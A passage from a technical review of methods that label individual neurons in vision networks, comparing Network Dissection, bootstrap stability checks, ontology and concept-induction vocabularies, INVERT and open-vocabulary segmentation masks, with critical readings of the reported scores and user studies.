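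In the highest activation range, the best-matching concepts included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Neither appears in CUB. The pool table neuron's IoU is nearly twice that of Mu and Andreas's sports-ground neuron, so judged by score alone, it would look like an unusually clear detector.

La Rosa and Gilpin call these concepts hallucinations of the bird classifier. The overlap is real, though, and there are at least two ways it could arise:

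- The neuron might respond to large, smooth green areas. In bird photographs these would be leaves or plumage, and in ADE20K many of them could be pool tables.
- The network may have learned from other photographs before it learned about birds. If these came from ImageNet, which has a class for pool tables, the neuron could be left over from that earlier training.

In both cases, the IoU describes where the neuron is active in photographs of rooms and streets, so it does not show which birds activate the neuron or whether the neuron helps to tell species apart. Range 5 contains the strongest activations that ADE20K produced, but the neuron might respond several times more strongly to the right bird.

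The problem is hard to see in the average scores. In range 5, the bird classifier's mean IoU was 0.052, compared with 0.070 for the Places365 network probed with the same dataset. In range 1 it was higher, at 0.248 compared with 0.219. The problem was clearer to the people who rated the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5, who gave the bird classifier's concepts 1.51 for relevance to the task, compared with 3.13 for the Places365 network's. Their ratings for whether the concepts appeared in the highlighted regions were much closer, at 3.17 and 3.53. When La Rosa and Gilpin probed the bird classifier with the bird photographs instead, using masks drawn by an open-vocabulary segmentation model, its mean IoU in range 5 rose to 0.077.

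### Seven sets of annotations for one network

The appendix to the same paper gives scores for the Places365 network with six more sets of human masks. The first row of the table below, ADE20K with 150 classes, covers all 512 neurons in the layer, while the other rows cover a random sample of 50, so it isn't directly comparable with them.

The appendix also includes scores for masks from a closed-vocabulary segmentation model, which assigns every pixel one of the labels it learned from the COCO dataset. These labels are the same for every set of photographs, so differences within the model's columns come from the images or from how well the model segments them.

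| Annotations | Neurons | Range 1: human masks | Range 1: model, fixed names | Range 5: human masks | Range 5: model, fixed names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, 150 classes | 512 | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| ADE20K, 847 classes | 50 | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.098 | 0.071 |
| Pascal VOC | 50 | 0.077 | 0.193 | 0.077 | 0.084 |
| Pascal-Context | 50 | 0.177 | 0.188 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| COCO-Stuff | 50 | 0.152 | 0.187 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
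| Cityscapes | 50 | 0.294 | 0.309 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 50 | 0.304 | 0.310 | 0.053 | 0.050 |

Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas, both sets of street photographs, have the highest scores in range 1 and the lowest in range 5, even with fixed names. Road, sky and buildings fill much of a typical street photograph, so their union scores highly as a default explanation for weak activations. The things that most strongly activate a scene network's neurons, such as beds and pool tables, are mostly absent from streets.

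The two columns in each row use the same images but different masks and concept names. The gap is largest for Pascal VOC in range 1, where the human masks score 0.077 and the model's masks score 0.193. Pascal VOC has human masks for only 20 kinds of object, so formulas built from them can't include the walls, grass and sky that weak activations tend to cover.

Comparing the two versions of ADE20K comes closest to changing only the vocabulary, since they label essentially the same photographs, one with 150 classes and the other with 847. In ranges 1 to 4, their scores with human masks differ by at most 0.001. In range 5, the score rises from 0.070 to 0.098. The different sample of neurons could explain some of that increase, but the score with fixed names rises by only 0.006 between the same two rows, which suggests that the larger vocabulary explains most of it. Precision rises from 0.137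 to 0.242 while recall hardly changes, as you would expect if narrower words had replaced broader ones. However, the score of 0.098 comes from only 50 neurons and has a standard error of about 0.01.

Neurons' formulas can change even when the average score barely does. Pascal VOC, Pascal-Context and COCO-Stuff all average 0.077 or 0.078 in range 5 with human masks, but the same neuron could have a different formula for each dataset. The swap between ADE20K and Pascal suggests that many neurons would.

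### Resampling the same images

Few networks have two suitable sets of annotated images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a check that needs only one. It uses the bootstrap, a standard statistical method for estimating how much a result depends on the particular sample:

1. Draw images at random from the probing dataset, returning each one after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. Some photographs will appear several times and others not at all.
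2. Find the neuron's label using the new set.
3. Repeat this many times (100 in their experiments) and count how often each label wins.

The counts give a set of candidate concepts instead of a single answer. The set starts with the most frequent label and adds the next most frequent until its labels account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If the label was "lamp" in 62 runs, "lampshade" in 21, "chandelier" in 13 and "table" in 4, the set would contain the first three.

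Yan and colleagues applied this to Network Dissection on three networks. A neuron's most frequent label appeared in 79.2% of the runs on average for a ResNet-50, and in 91.3% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. For ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, the figure was only 27.8%, and it took seven labels on average to cover 90% of the runs. A single published label for a ConvNeXt-Base neuron would therefore depend largely on which photographs happened to be in the dataset.

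They also prove a lower bound on the probability that the candidate set contains the right concept. The proof makes three assumptions:

- the images are independent draws from one distribution;
- the right concept is among the candidates;
- over that whole distribution, its score is higher than every other candidate's by at least some margin Δ.

Let p be the largest chance that a single run picks the wrong concept. If the concepts picked in 95 of the 100 runs don't include the right one, at most five runs picked it, which is very unlikely when p is small. The paper gives two conflicting versions of the resulting bound, with p and 1 − p swapped, so this reasoning is more reliable than either formula.

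How small p is depends on the margin. For IoU, their results give

p = 2|C| · exp(−nΔ²/2),

where |C| is the number of candidates and n is the number of images in which the neuron or the concept is active. With 1,000 candidates and n = 1,000, a margin of 0.2 makes p about 0.000004. A margin of 0.1 makes the formula exceed 1, so it guarantees nothing. For a margin of 0.01, n would have to be more than 150,000, and ADE20K has only about 20,000 images. Competing formulas for a neuron often differ by less than 0.01, so the guarantee will rarely apply to them, although the counts are still useful as a rough measure of stability.

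The proof also assumes the 100 runs are independent, but they all draw on the same photographs. If the original dataset happens to have a lamp above nearly every pool table, nearly every resampled version will too, and the runs will tend to produce the same error.

Resampling also can't reveal a concept that is missing from the vocabulary. In the earlier rails example, "fire escape" scored 0.25 and "cradle" 0.23, so the runs might alternate between the two, but none could return "vertical rails". If "fire escape" had scored much higher than "cradle", all 100 runs might have returned it. Resampling can't make up for missing images either. Every resampled version of ADE20K still consists mostly of rooms and streets, so the bird classifier's neuron with an IoU of 0.328 for "pool table" would probably keep that label in almost every run.

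## Widening the vocabulary with ontologies, trained segmenters and image labels

Researchers have added concepts and images that resampling can't supply, using methods that take less work than drawing new masks by hand. They have derived general concepts from specific ones, had a trained model draw the masks, or used labels for whole images instead of masks.

### General concepts from specific ones

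An ontology is a list of concepts and the relations between them. The useful relation here is "is a kind of". A cat is a kind of animal, so every pixel that shows a cat also shows an animal. Massidda and Bacciu (2022), in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this relation to make masks for concepts that no annotator had marked. They linked Broden's 672 object labels to WordNet and gave each general concept the union of the masks of the concepts below it in the hierarchy. For example, the mask for "animal" contains every pixel labeled "cat", "dog" and so on. This gave them 1,177 concepts.

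OR also produces a union, so "animal" has the same mask as a long formula that lists every annotated animal. The ontology helps because formulas are limited in length. With a limit of three concepts, "animal" uses one place and leaves two for other concepts. Without a limit, OR could already express everything the ontology adds. Massidda and Bacciu assigned single concepts rather than formulas, so every general concept added something they could not otherwise express.

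The method can't supply finer concepts. WordNet lists "Siamese cat" under "cat", but a mask labeled only "cat" doesn't show whether the cat is Siamese. The method can't supply parts such as "leg" either, because a leg is not a kind of cat.

The general masks also inherit the gaps in the specific ones. "Animal" covers only the animals that someone labeled, so an unlabeled hedgehog counts as background. WordNet also groups things by meaning rather than appearance. Cradles, buses and fire escapes probably have no closer common category than "artifact", which covers most things in a room or street, so the ontology would not have helped explain the rails neuron.

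In AlexNet, more than half of the concepts that matched a neuron by IoU came from the ontology, although such concepts make up only about 43% of the enlarged vocabulary. Their larger masks may explain this, since a concept mask much smaller than the neuron mask can't reach a high IoU.

Broader concepts don't always score higher, though. For one ResNet-18 neuron, "house" had an IoU of 0.098, while the broader "shelter" and "building" had 0.035 and 0.031. Massidda and Bacciu also scored concepts by the share of their pixels on which the neuron is active. The same neuron's highest-scoring concepts on this measure were "bandstand" (0.631), "pavilion" (0.568) and "shed" (0.469). They recommend this score for polysemantic neurons because it can be high for several unrelated concepts at once. However, it doesn't count activity outside the concept's pixels, so a rare concept can score highly while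 accounting for very little of the neuron's activity.

### Concept induction over two million classes

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, worked with a far larger hierarchy, about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They used concept induction, a search for a logical description that fits one set of examples and not another. For each neuron, the procedure is:

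1. Collect the images that activate the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum (the positive examples) and those that reach at most 20% (the negative examples).
2. Attach each image to the hierarchy through the objects annotated in it.
3. Find the class, or the combination of classes joined by AND, that best separates the two sets. The score, called coverage, is the share of the examples sorted correctly.
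4. Search Google Images for the resulting label and check whether the pictures activate the neuron.

The program used here, from *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (2018), can handle such a large hierarchy because it calls a logical reasoner only once. Earlier programs for this task called one for every candidate description.

Step 2 leaves far fewer than two million classes usable. It placed an ADE20K image in the class "door" only if an annotator had labeled an object in it with exactly that name. A class with no annotated object anywhere below it contains no images, so it can't describe the positive examples. The search can therefore choose only from ADE20K's object names and the more general classes above them.

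Dalal and colleagues tested 64 neurons near the output of a network that recognizes ten types of scene. Coverage was above 0.96 for every neuron that was active at all. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the downloaded pictures activated the neuron, and only 20 labels met this threshold.

| Neuron | Label | Coverage | Activated by pictures of the label | Activated by other pictures |
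|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 16 | mountain AND bushes | 0.995 | 87.0% | 25.0% |
| 43 | central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 58 | plank AND casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% |

Neuron 58 has the highest coverage in the table but a useless label, probably because negative examples greatly outnumber positive ones. With 5 positive and 995 negative images, a description that fits no image still classifies 99.5% of them correctly. The confirmation rule ignores the other images, so neuron 43's label counts as confirmed even though nearly everything activates the neuron.

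The confirmation rule may also be weaker than stated. According to the 2023 paper, a picture counts only if it brings the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum activation, a threshold of 8.72 for neuron 1. The paper reports that 43 of 47 test pictures did so, but that the mean activation over all 47 was 4.17. If 43 had reached 8.72, the mean would be close to 8 or higher, so any activation above zero probably counted.

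Dalal and colleagues ran a stricter check on pictures held back from the confirmation step. They compared activations with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the values and checks whether one group tends to rank higher than the other. For 19 of the 20 labels, pictures of the label ranked significantly higher than other pictures. "Central reservation" also passed because its pictures activate neuron 43 more strongly than others do, even if the others also activate it.

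A follow-up paper, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), compares concept induction with CLIP-Dissect, which chooses words with a vision-language embedding, and GPT-4, which received lists of the objects annotated in the positive and negative images. Concept induction produced 19 significant labels, CLIP-Dissect 8 and GPT-4 25. The paper favors concept induction because many of the other two methods' labels were repeats. It counts 19 distinct labels for concept induction, 5 for CLIP-Dissect and 12 for GPT-4.

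The 2023 paper suggested that objects might be the wrong vocabulary, since a neuron could respond to lines, contrast or color. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, followed this up by replacing object labels with 338 measurements that a program makes on each image, such as edge strength or texture coarseness. They turned ranges of these values into classes. Much as with Broden's colors, no one has to annotate anything. They probed four networks on small patches of farm photographs, and most patches showed little or none of the crop. On held-out patches, 13,164 of 48,013 neuron-feature pairs (27.4%) passed the tests. The rate was 40.2% in middle layers and 12.0% in deep ones.

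That pattern fits the idea that simple visual properties describe earlier layers better, and it suggests that measurements can fill Broden's gap in edges and patterns but can't replace object names in the last layers. The rates don't describe whole layers, because Dalal and colleagues selected 50 neurons per layer for varied activity and a link to the network's confidence. The descriptions are also harder to read. Most people would get little from "a middling response to a Gabor filter", which is a filter that detects stripes at a given spacing and angle.

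### Masks drawn by a trained model

A trained closed-vocabulary segmentation model can label as many new images as needed. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used such a model in place of human-annotated masks. The rest of Network Dissection stayed much the same, except that the neuron mask held the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%.

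The segmenter was trained on ADE20K and could mark 335 objects, 1,452 parts and 25 materials. A separate rule assigned 11 color names. Bau and colleagues created 1,340 of the parts without annotation, by cutting the box around each object in half to get a top, a bottom, a left and a right. The model had learned only the remaining 112 or so. This is an easy but crude way to get finer concepts that a hierarchy can't supply, since the top half of a person, for example, is only a rough proxy for a head.

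The main advantage of a trained segmenter is that researchers can use images in which nobody has outlined the concepts. This let Bau and colleagues probe VGG-16, a scene classifier, with photographs from Places365, the dataset it was trained on. Ramaswamy and colleagues later recommended matching the probe images to the training data in this way. Among the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer, Bau and colleagues found matches for 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors, using the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04.

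With a trained segmenter, researchers could also use images generated by a network. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, one layer had 19 neurons that matched objects and 41 that matched parts. In another that generates churches, switching off the 20 neurons that best matched "tree" reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Without the segmenter, an annotator would have had to outline the trees in each new picture to measure this.

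The model's masks are inaccurate, with an average IoU against human annotations of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A neuron that detected a typical object perfectly would therefore score only about 0.23 against the model's mask for it, and a proxy concept might score higher. Errors in rare classes probably pull the averages down, so masks for common concepts such as "tree" should be more accurate than these figures suggest.

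Bau and colleagues tested one neuron on ImageNet, using labels made by people instead of the segmentation model's masks. The neuron's best match was "airplane", with an IoU of 0.09 against those masks. Despite this low IoU, a simple threshold on its activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The list of classes stays fixed however many images the model labels. To add "shop window", someone would have to outline shop windows in many photographs and train the model again. An image from an unfamiliar domain, such as an X-ray, would receive labels from the same list of rooms, streets and furniture. In 2025, La Rosa and Gilpin updated the approach as a baseline for their open-vocabulary method. They used a newer model, Mask2Former, and replaced single concepts with formulas, but the baseline is still limited to the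 COCO labels.

### Formulas from labels for whole images

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, a method that needs only labels for whether an image shows a concept, not masks. INVERT reduces each activation map to one number, normally the average, and runs a beam search over formulas much as Mu and Andreas did. Combining lists of images takes much less computation than combining masks.

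The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it:

AUC = (pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation) / (all pairs of one image with and one without).

Suppose three images with a concept have activations of 5, 4 and 1, and four without it have 3, 2, 0 and 0. If each image with the concept is paired with each image without it, the one with the concept has the higher activation in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A neuron unrelated to the concept would score about 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. Unlike IoU, AUC doesn't require a threshold.

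AUC also barely penalizes a concept that is too narrow. Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. If a neuron responded equally to beagles and pugs and to nothing else, a beagle photograph would activate it more than all 49,900 photographs of other things and, on average, half of the 50 pug photographs. "Beagle" would therefore have an AUC of 0.9995, only slightly below the 1.0 for "beagle OR pug". With IoU over whole images, the scores would be 0.5 and 1.

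INVERT therefore lets the user set a minimum share of images that a formula must cover. Raising it for one ResNet-18 neuron gave these results:

| Formula | Share of images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.960 |
| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.923 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.823 |

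The user's setting and the neuron both determine how general the words are. The general words again come from WordNet, which supplied 473 categories above the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each ImageNet picture belongs to only one class, so no picture matches an AND of two classes, and explanations mostly use OR and AND NOT.

The AUC is a rescaled Mann-Whitney statistic, so Bykov and colleagues can compute a p-value for each formula. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the concept were unrelated to the activation. For one neuron, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005. Network Dissection has no such test, which is a weakness given how low its scores are.

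However, the test is easy to pass. With 50 pictures of a concept among 50,000, an AUC of about 0.58 is already significant at the usual 5% level. INVERT also reports the best of many candidates. For a neuron with random activations, about 74 of the 1,473 concepts would pass by chance, even before counting combinations. Chance selection could explain an AUC near 0.6, but not one of 0.96. Dalal and colleagues largely avoid the problem by testing each label on pictures that were not used to choose it.

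Bykov and colleagues also tested INVERT on output neurons, whose correct labels are known from the network's task.

| Network | Task | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | segmentation | 95.06% | 98.77% |
| FCN | segmentation | 95.24% | 95.24% |
| ResNet-18 | classification | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogLeNet | classification | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | classification | 19.1% | 86.9% |

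The large gaps in the last three rows are weak evidence about masks in general. A classifier's output neuron gives one number per image, so it has no activation map to compare with a mask, and the masks were only rectangles around the objects. The segmentation networks allow a fairer comparison. There the methods differ by about three neurons in one network and by none in the other, so image labels seem to be enough for clear detectors.

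Image labels are less likely to be enough for neurons in the middle of a network, where correlated concepts matter more. They don't show whether a neuron's activity lies on a pool table or on the lamp above it, so only pictures with one and not the other can separate the two. Averaging the activation map also loses information, because a strong response to a small object and a weak response to the whole scene can have the same average.

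Image labels also change what the connectives mean. With masks, "cat AND white" marks the white parts of cats, but with image labels it is true of any picture that has a cat and something white, such as a black cat on a white sofa. "Pool table AND lamp" is empty with masks, but with image labels it can describe a neuron that responds only when both are present. Such formulas require a dataset that gives each picture several labels. Because INVERT ignores location, it can also be used on neurons that have no activation map. It is the only one of the six methods compared in *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) that builds formulas for such neurons.

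INVERT still depends on labels, as Bykov and colleagues acknowledge. Networks trained on ImageNet are known to detect Chinese watermarks, which have no ImageNet label. INVERT first labeled one ResNet-18 neuron "African chameleon". After Bykov and colleagues added 50 pictures overlaid with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. A program made and labeled the new pictures, so adding the concepts took almost no work, but the researchers first had to suspect that watermarks played a role.

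## Drawing concept masks with open-vocabulary segmentation

The closed-vocabulary baseline can mark only the classes in its training labels. In La Rosa and Gilpin's main method, the user types the names of the concepts to mark. Adding "shop window" requires typing it and running the segmentation model again, without drawing new outlines or retraining the model.

### From a typed list to a formula

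The procedure has five steps:

1. The user lists concepts and divides them into subsets, usually by granularity. For birds, one subset could contain species and another could contain body parts. No name may appear in two subsets.
2. For each subset, an open-vocabulary segmentation model gives every pixel of the probing images one name from that subset. With three subsets, each pixel ends up with three names.
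3. A program turns the result into one mask per name, with a 1 for each pixel that has the name and a 0 for the rest.
4. The usual beam search finds a formula of up to three concepts whose mask matches the neuron mask. It can draw on one subset or on all of them.
5. The user can inspect the formula, change the list and run the procedure again. Only the subsets that changed need new masks.

The segmentation model replaces the annotator in steps 2 and 3. The activation ranges, the connectives and the IoU score do not change.

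The choice of concept subsets affects the explanation. For neuron 19 of the bird classifier, La Rosa and Gilpin computed one formula from all the subsets, one from species, colors and shapes, and one from body parts. The first had the highest IoU, but the other two showed that the neuron also matches particular species, colored birds and parts of those birds. A formula limited to three concepts leaves out weaker matches like these, so restricting the search to certain subsets can reveal them. However, a reader who sees only one formula could mistake the neuron for a species detector or a wing detector, depending on the subset.

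### How a segmenter handles a new name

A closed-vocabulary segmenter ends in a layer with one set of learned weights per class, so adding a class requires more training. Open-vocabulary models instead compare image vectors with text vectors. Most of them build on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. CLIP's text encoder turns any phrase into a vector, including names absent from the segmenter's training labels.

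Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoCo-SAM3*, write the comparison as

u_c(x) = e_c · f(x),

where f(x) is the image vector at position x and e_c is the text vector for the name c, both scaled to length 1. Suppose the similarities at one position are 0.31 for "shop window", 0.27 for "door" and 0.22 for "wall". The position gets the name "shop window". If the user had left that name out, the same position would have become a door.

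CLIP alone segments images badly because it was trained to match whole pictures with whole captions. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it reached a mean IoU of only 3.2% with ADE20K's human masks. CAT-Seg, which La Rosa and Gilpin used for most of their experiments, stores the similarity between every name and every image position in an array. Further layers, trained on photographs with annotated masks, refine this array. Human annotation therefore still contributes to the outlines, but the annotators worked on other photographs and didn't need to know which names a later user would type.

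### Why the logic stays outside the text encoder

For "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", the text encoder only has to represent "water", "river" and "blue". The program then combines their masks, so AND, OR and NOT have exact meanings.

A user could instead type "water that isn't blue" as a name. The mask would then depend on the text encoder's vector for this phrase, which could be close to the vector for "blue water" because both phrases contain "water" and "blue". Combining the masks for "water" and "blue" avoids that problem, although any mistakes in those masks carry over into the formula.

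OR also works within a single subset, but AND and AND NOT are useful only across subsets. Within a subset each pixel has one name, so if "cat" and "black" are in the same subset, "cat AND black" is empty and "cat AND NOT black" is the same as "cat". To describe black cats, the user has to put the colors in a separate subset or type "black cat".

This affects the main experiment, which used ADE20K's 150 class names, apparently as a single subset. The human masks for these classes don't overlap either, so both sets of formulas could express little more than "A OR B OR C". The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the masks combine under AND or NOT.

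### Scores for the Places365 network

In range 5, the mean IoU for the Places365 network's 512 neurons was 0.079 with CAT-Seg's masks, 0.070 with human masks and 0.065 with the closed-vocabulary model's masks. In range 3, the three means were within 0.004 of each other. CAT-Seg's range 3 mean, 0.105, comes from the paper's appendix because the main table repeats the range 2 results in the range 3 row.

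With 512 neurons, each mean has a standard error of about 0.002, so CAT-Seg's lead of 0.009 over human masks is probably not just sampling noise. The lead comes from wider coverage, since the formulas covered 21.4% of the neurons' activity with CAT-Seg's masks and 18.3% with human masks, while precision hardly changed (0.139 and 0.137).

La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the experiment with four other open-vocabulary models. The table gives the mean IoU in range 5, with the standard deviation across neurons. The bird classifier has no row for human masks because its photographs lack suitable ones.

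| Source of the masks | Places365 network | Bird classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.070 ± 0.044 | – |
| Closed vocabulary (Mask2Former) | 0.065 ± 0.034 | 0.029 ± 0.014 |
| CAT-Seg | 0.079 ± 0.044 | 0.077 ± 0.024 |
| SED | 0.081 ± 0.044 | 0.068 ± 0.023 |
| SCAN | 0.082 ± 0.044 | 0.060 ± 0.021 |
| MasQCLIP | 0.075 ± 0.036 | 0.059 ± 0.019 |
| OpenSeed | 0.064 ± 0.038 | 0.042 ± 0.016 |

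La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that the quality of the explanations doesn't strictly depend on the choice of segmentation model. This is reasonable for the Places365 network, where four of the five models score within 0.007 of each other, but harder to accept for the bird classifier, where CAT-Seg scores almost twice as high as OpenSeed. Part of the reason for this gap is that they developed the list of bird concepts with CAT-Seg and reused it for the other models. They note that the other models might do better with their own lists, which suggests that a vocabulary that works well for one segmenter may not work well for another.

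Similar averages don't mean similar formulas either, as the 44% disagreement between human and model labels in range 5 showed. La Rosa and Gilpin don't report how often two segmenters lead to the same formula for the same neuron.

### A vocabulary for birds

The bird classifier is the kind of case the method is meant for. La Rosa and Gilpin took the concept names from the bird dataset's lists of species and attributes, without using the annotations themselves. After several rounds of changes, they had these subsets:

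- species, such as "black footed albatross";
- colors, such as "blue bird";
- body shapes, such as "long-legged bird";
- parts, such as "bird's wing";
- colored parts, such as "blue bird's wing";
- shapes of parts, such as "curved bird's bill";
- patterns on parts, such as "solid bird's breast";
- ADE20K's class names, for backgrounds such as water and for neurons that respond to animals in general.

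In range 5, the open-vocabulary formulas had a mean IoU of 0.077, compared with 0.029 for the closed-vocabulary formulas. The closed-vocabulary model had learned the label "bird" from COCO but no labels for wings, bills or species, so it marked the whole bird. The closed-vocabulary formulas covered 67% of the neurons' activity, but the neurons were active on only 3% of the pixels those formulas covered. The open-vocabulary formulas covered 19% of the activity, and the neurons were active on 13% of the pixels they covered.

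The closed model did better in range 1, with 0.388 against 0.357. Activations in this range are weak and spread over large areas, which general words such as "bird" and "sky" describe well enough. The specific names help mainly where a neuron is most selective.

The methods here differ in both segmenter and vocabulary, and the vocabulary took a good deal of manual work. La Rosa and Gilpin found, for example, that including "bird's" in the names of parts gave better masks. The paper doesn't give a score for the unrefined list, so it is hard to say how well the method would have done on a first attempt. Users refine the list after inspecting formulas computed from the same photographs used for the final scores, so some of the lead over the closed model could come from fitting the list to those photographs. Testing on a second set of bird photographs, kept aside until the list was final, would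 have settled this.

### What the raters saw

La Rosa and Gilpin recruited 100 people with experience of AI evaluation tasks through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. They excluded three who finished in less than ten minutes, since the median time was about half an hour. The participants looked at photographs in which only the neuron's active regions were visible. They rated, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many of the formula's concepts appeared in those regions, matched their level of detail, or were relevant to the network's task.

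| Network and question | Human masks | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365: concepts appear | 3.53 | 3.10 | 3.53 |
| Places365: level of detail | 2.98 | 2.60 | 3.19 |
| Places365: relevance | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| Birds: concepts appear | 3.17 | 3.83 | 3.32 |
| Birds: level of detail | 3.08 | 3.22 | 3.27 |
| Birds: relevance | 1.51 | 2.59 | 4.30 |

The human masks for the bird classifier have low relevance because they were borrowed from ADE20K. The open vocabulary scored 4.30, and La Rosa and Gilpin report a p-value below 0.001 for its lead over each of the other methods.

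Much of that lead may well come from the word list alone. The participants rated a concept as relevant if it helps to tell bird species apart, and nearly every name in the bird vocabulary does, because La Rosa and Gilpin took the names from a list of species and their distinguishing features. A formula drawn at random from this list might also get a high score. Asking whether the concepts appear in the active regions is a better test of how well the formula matches the neuron, and on that question the closed model scored higher, at 3.83 against 3.32.

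Each method explained a different set of neurons. Each network had 60 questions, each about a different neuron, with 20 for each method. If La Rosa and Gilpin spread the questions evenly, each average in the table covers only six or seven neurons, so a method could score higher because its neurons happened to be easier to describe. The significance tests also overstate the certainty if they treated every rating as independent, because many people rated the same few formulas.

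La Rosa and Gilpin considered asking people to rank the three explanations of a neuron, but decided against it because formulas based on ADE20K would have looked absurd next to photographs of birds. They also mention that closed-vocabulary formulas often have just one concept, which leaves only "none" or "all" as sensible answers, and that participants then tended to choose the higher of the two. They think overlap scores should remain the main way to evaluate these explanations.

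### Every pixel must take a name

The segmenter has to give each pixel a name from the subset, even if none fits. If the only choices are "door", "wall" and "floor", it has to label a horse as one of the three. If it labels the horse "door", the horse's pixels count as misses for a neuron that detects doors, and as correct door detections for a neuron that responds to horses.

When La Rosa and Gilpin gave CAT-Seg the names of Pascal VOC's 20 kinds of object, the mean IoU for 50 Places365 neurons in range 5 was 0.051, compared with 0.077 for the human masks. The formulas covered more of the neurons' activity (36% instead of 25%), but precision fell from 0.106 to 0.058. This is probably because CAT-Seg had to label walls, grass and sky as objects such as sofas, sheep or airplanes, which made the masks much too large. All five open-vocabulary models had a mean IoU between 0.051 and 0.058, so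 the problem wasn't limited to CAT-Seg.

A user can add names such as "background" and "other" to the list to catch whatever the other names miss. La Rosa and Gilpin did this with the birds, then excluded the resulting masks from the formulas. How well this works depends on the segmenter, because only some models were trained with a background class.

A pixel can have only one name from each subset, even when two would be correct, such as "cat" and "animal" for a pixel on a cat. Which name it gets depends on the data used to train the segmenter and its text encoder. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore advise users to put general and specific names in different subsets, so that no two names in a subset could describe the same thing. This requires a good idea of how the names relate before segmentation begins, much like the ontologies described earlier.

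Using more subsets has other drawbacks. Each subset needs its own pass through the images, which took CAT-Seg about 25 minutes for the bird photographs. Each also has to be reasonably complete, or the model will assign its names to things they don't describe.

Memory limits how long the list of concept names can be. The segmenter stores a score for every name at every pixel before it picks a name for each pixel. At 512 by 512 pixels and four bytes per score, 10,000 names would need about 10.5 gigabytes for a single image. Splitting the list into subsets reduces peak memory use, but the segmenter then no longer compares scores across subsets, so two names for the same thing could each get a full mask.

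### Patterns are harder to ask for

An open-vocabulary segmenter accepts any text, but it doesn't produce good masks for every kind of concept. Many segmenters insert each concept's name into fixed sentences, such as "a photo of a {}", before the text encoder processes it. That works for "lamp" or "tree", but "horizontal lines" becomes "a photo of a horizontal lines", an odd phrase that few captions on the web would resemble.

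La Rosa and Gilpin tried templates that suited neuron explanations better, but both the masks and the explanations got worse. They suspect that the segmenters had adapted to their original templates during training, so even small changes produced prompts too unlike the ones they had learned from. If so, better templates would require more training. Patterns were already one of the most thinly covered categories in Broden, and although this method lets a user name a pattern, there is little assurance that the segmenter can find it.

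### Adding a name can redraw the other masks

La Rosa and Gilpin point out that the search discards an added name that scores poorly. By then, however, the segmentation model may have assigned the new name pixels that previously belonged to the old ones.

In a hypothetical example, a neuron is active on exactly the 1,000 pixels that the segmenter labels "bed", so "bed" has an IoU of 1. The user then adds "furniture" to the same subset, and the segmenter now labels 400 of the bed pixels "furniture", along with 5,000 pixels of tables and wardrobes.

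| Formula | Pixels in its mask | Shared with the neuron mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed, before the change | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| bed | 600 | 600 | 0.60 |
| furniture | 5,400 | 400 | 0.07 |
| bed OR furniture | 6,000 | 1,000 | 0.17 |

The search returns "bed" and ignores "furniture", as La Rosa and Gilpin expect, but the score has dropped from 1 to 0.60. If "mattress" in another subset had an IoU of 0.70, it would now replace "bed". The earlier proof that a larger vocabulary can't lower the best score therefore doesn't apply here.

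La Rosa and Gilpin explain in their appendix that adding a name to the list changes the segmenter's scores for the whole subset, and that the pixels with the most uncertain labels are the most likely to switch. In their refinements, only the concepts after NOT changed, and these were largely interchangeable. They expect bigger shifts when a new name fills a gap in the list, which is the usual reason for adding one.

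A user can avoid the problem by putting the new name in a separate subset. The old masks then don't change, and the best score can't fall if the search is exact. The new subset needs enough other names to cover the rest of each image, and the user can't copy them from the old subset because no name may appear twice.

### When the segmenter and the network make the same mistake

When the segmenter and the probed network make the same error, it can raise a formula's score, as in the earlier example of tanks and arcade machines. The shared error can also hide part of what a neuron responds to, especially if both models learned from photographs in which the same things tend to appear together.

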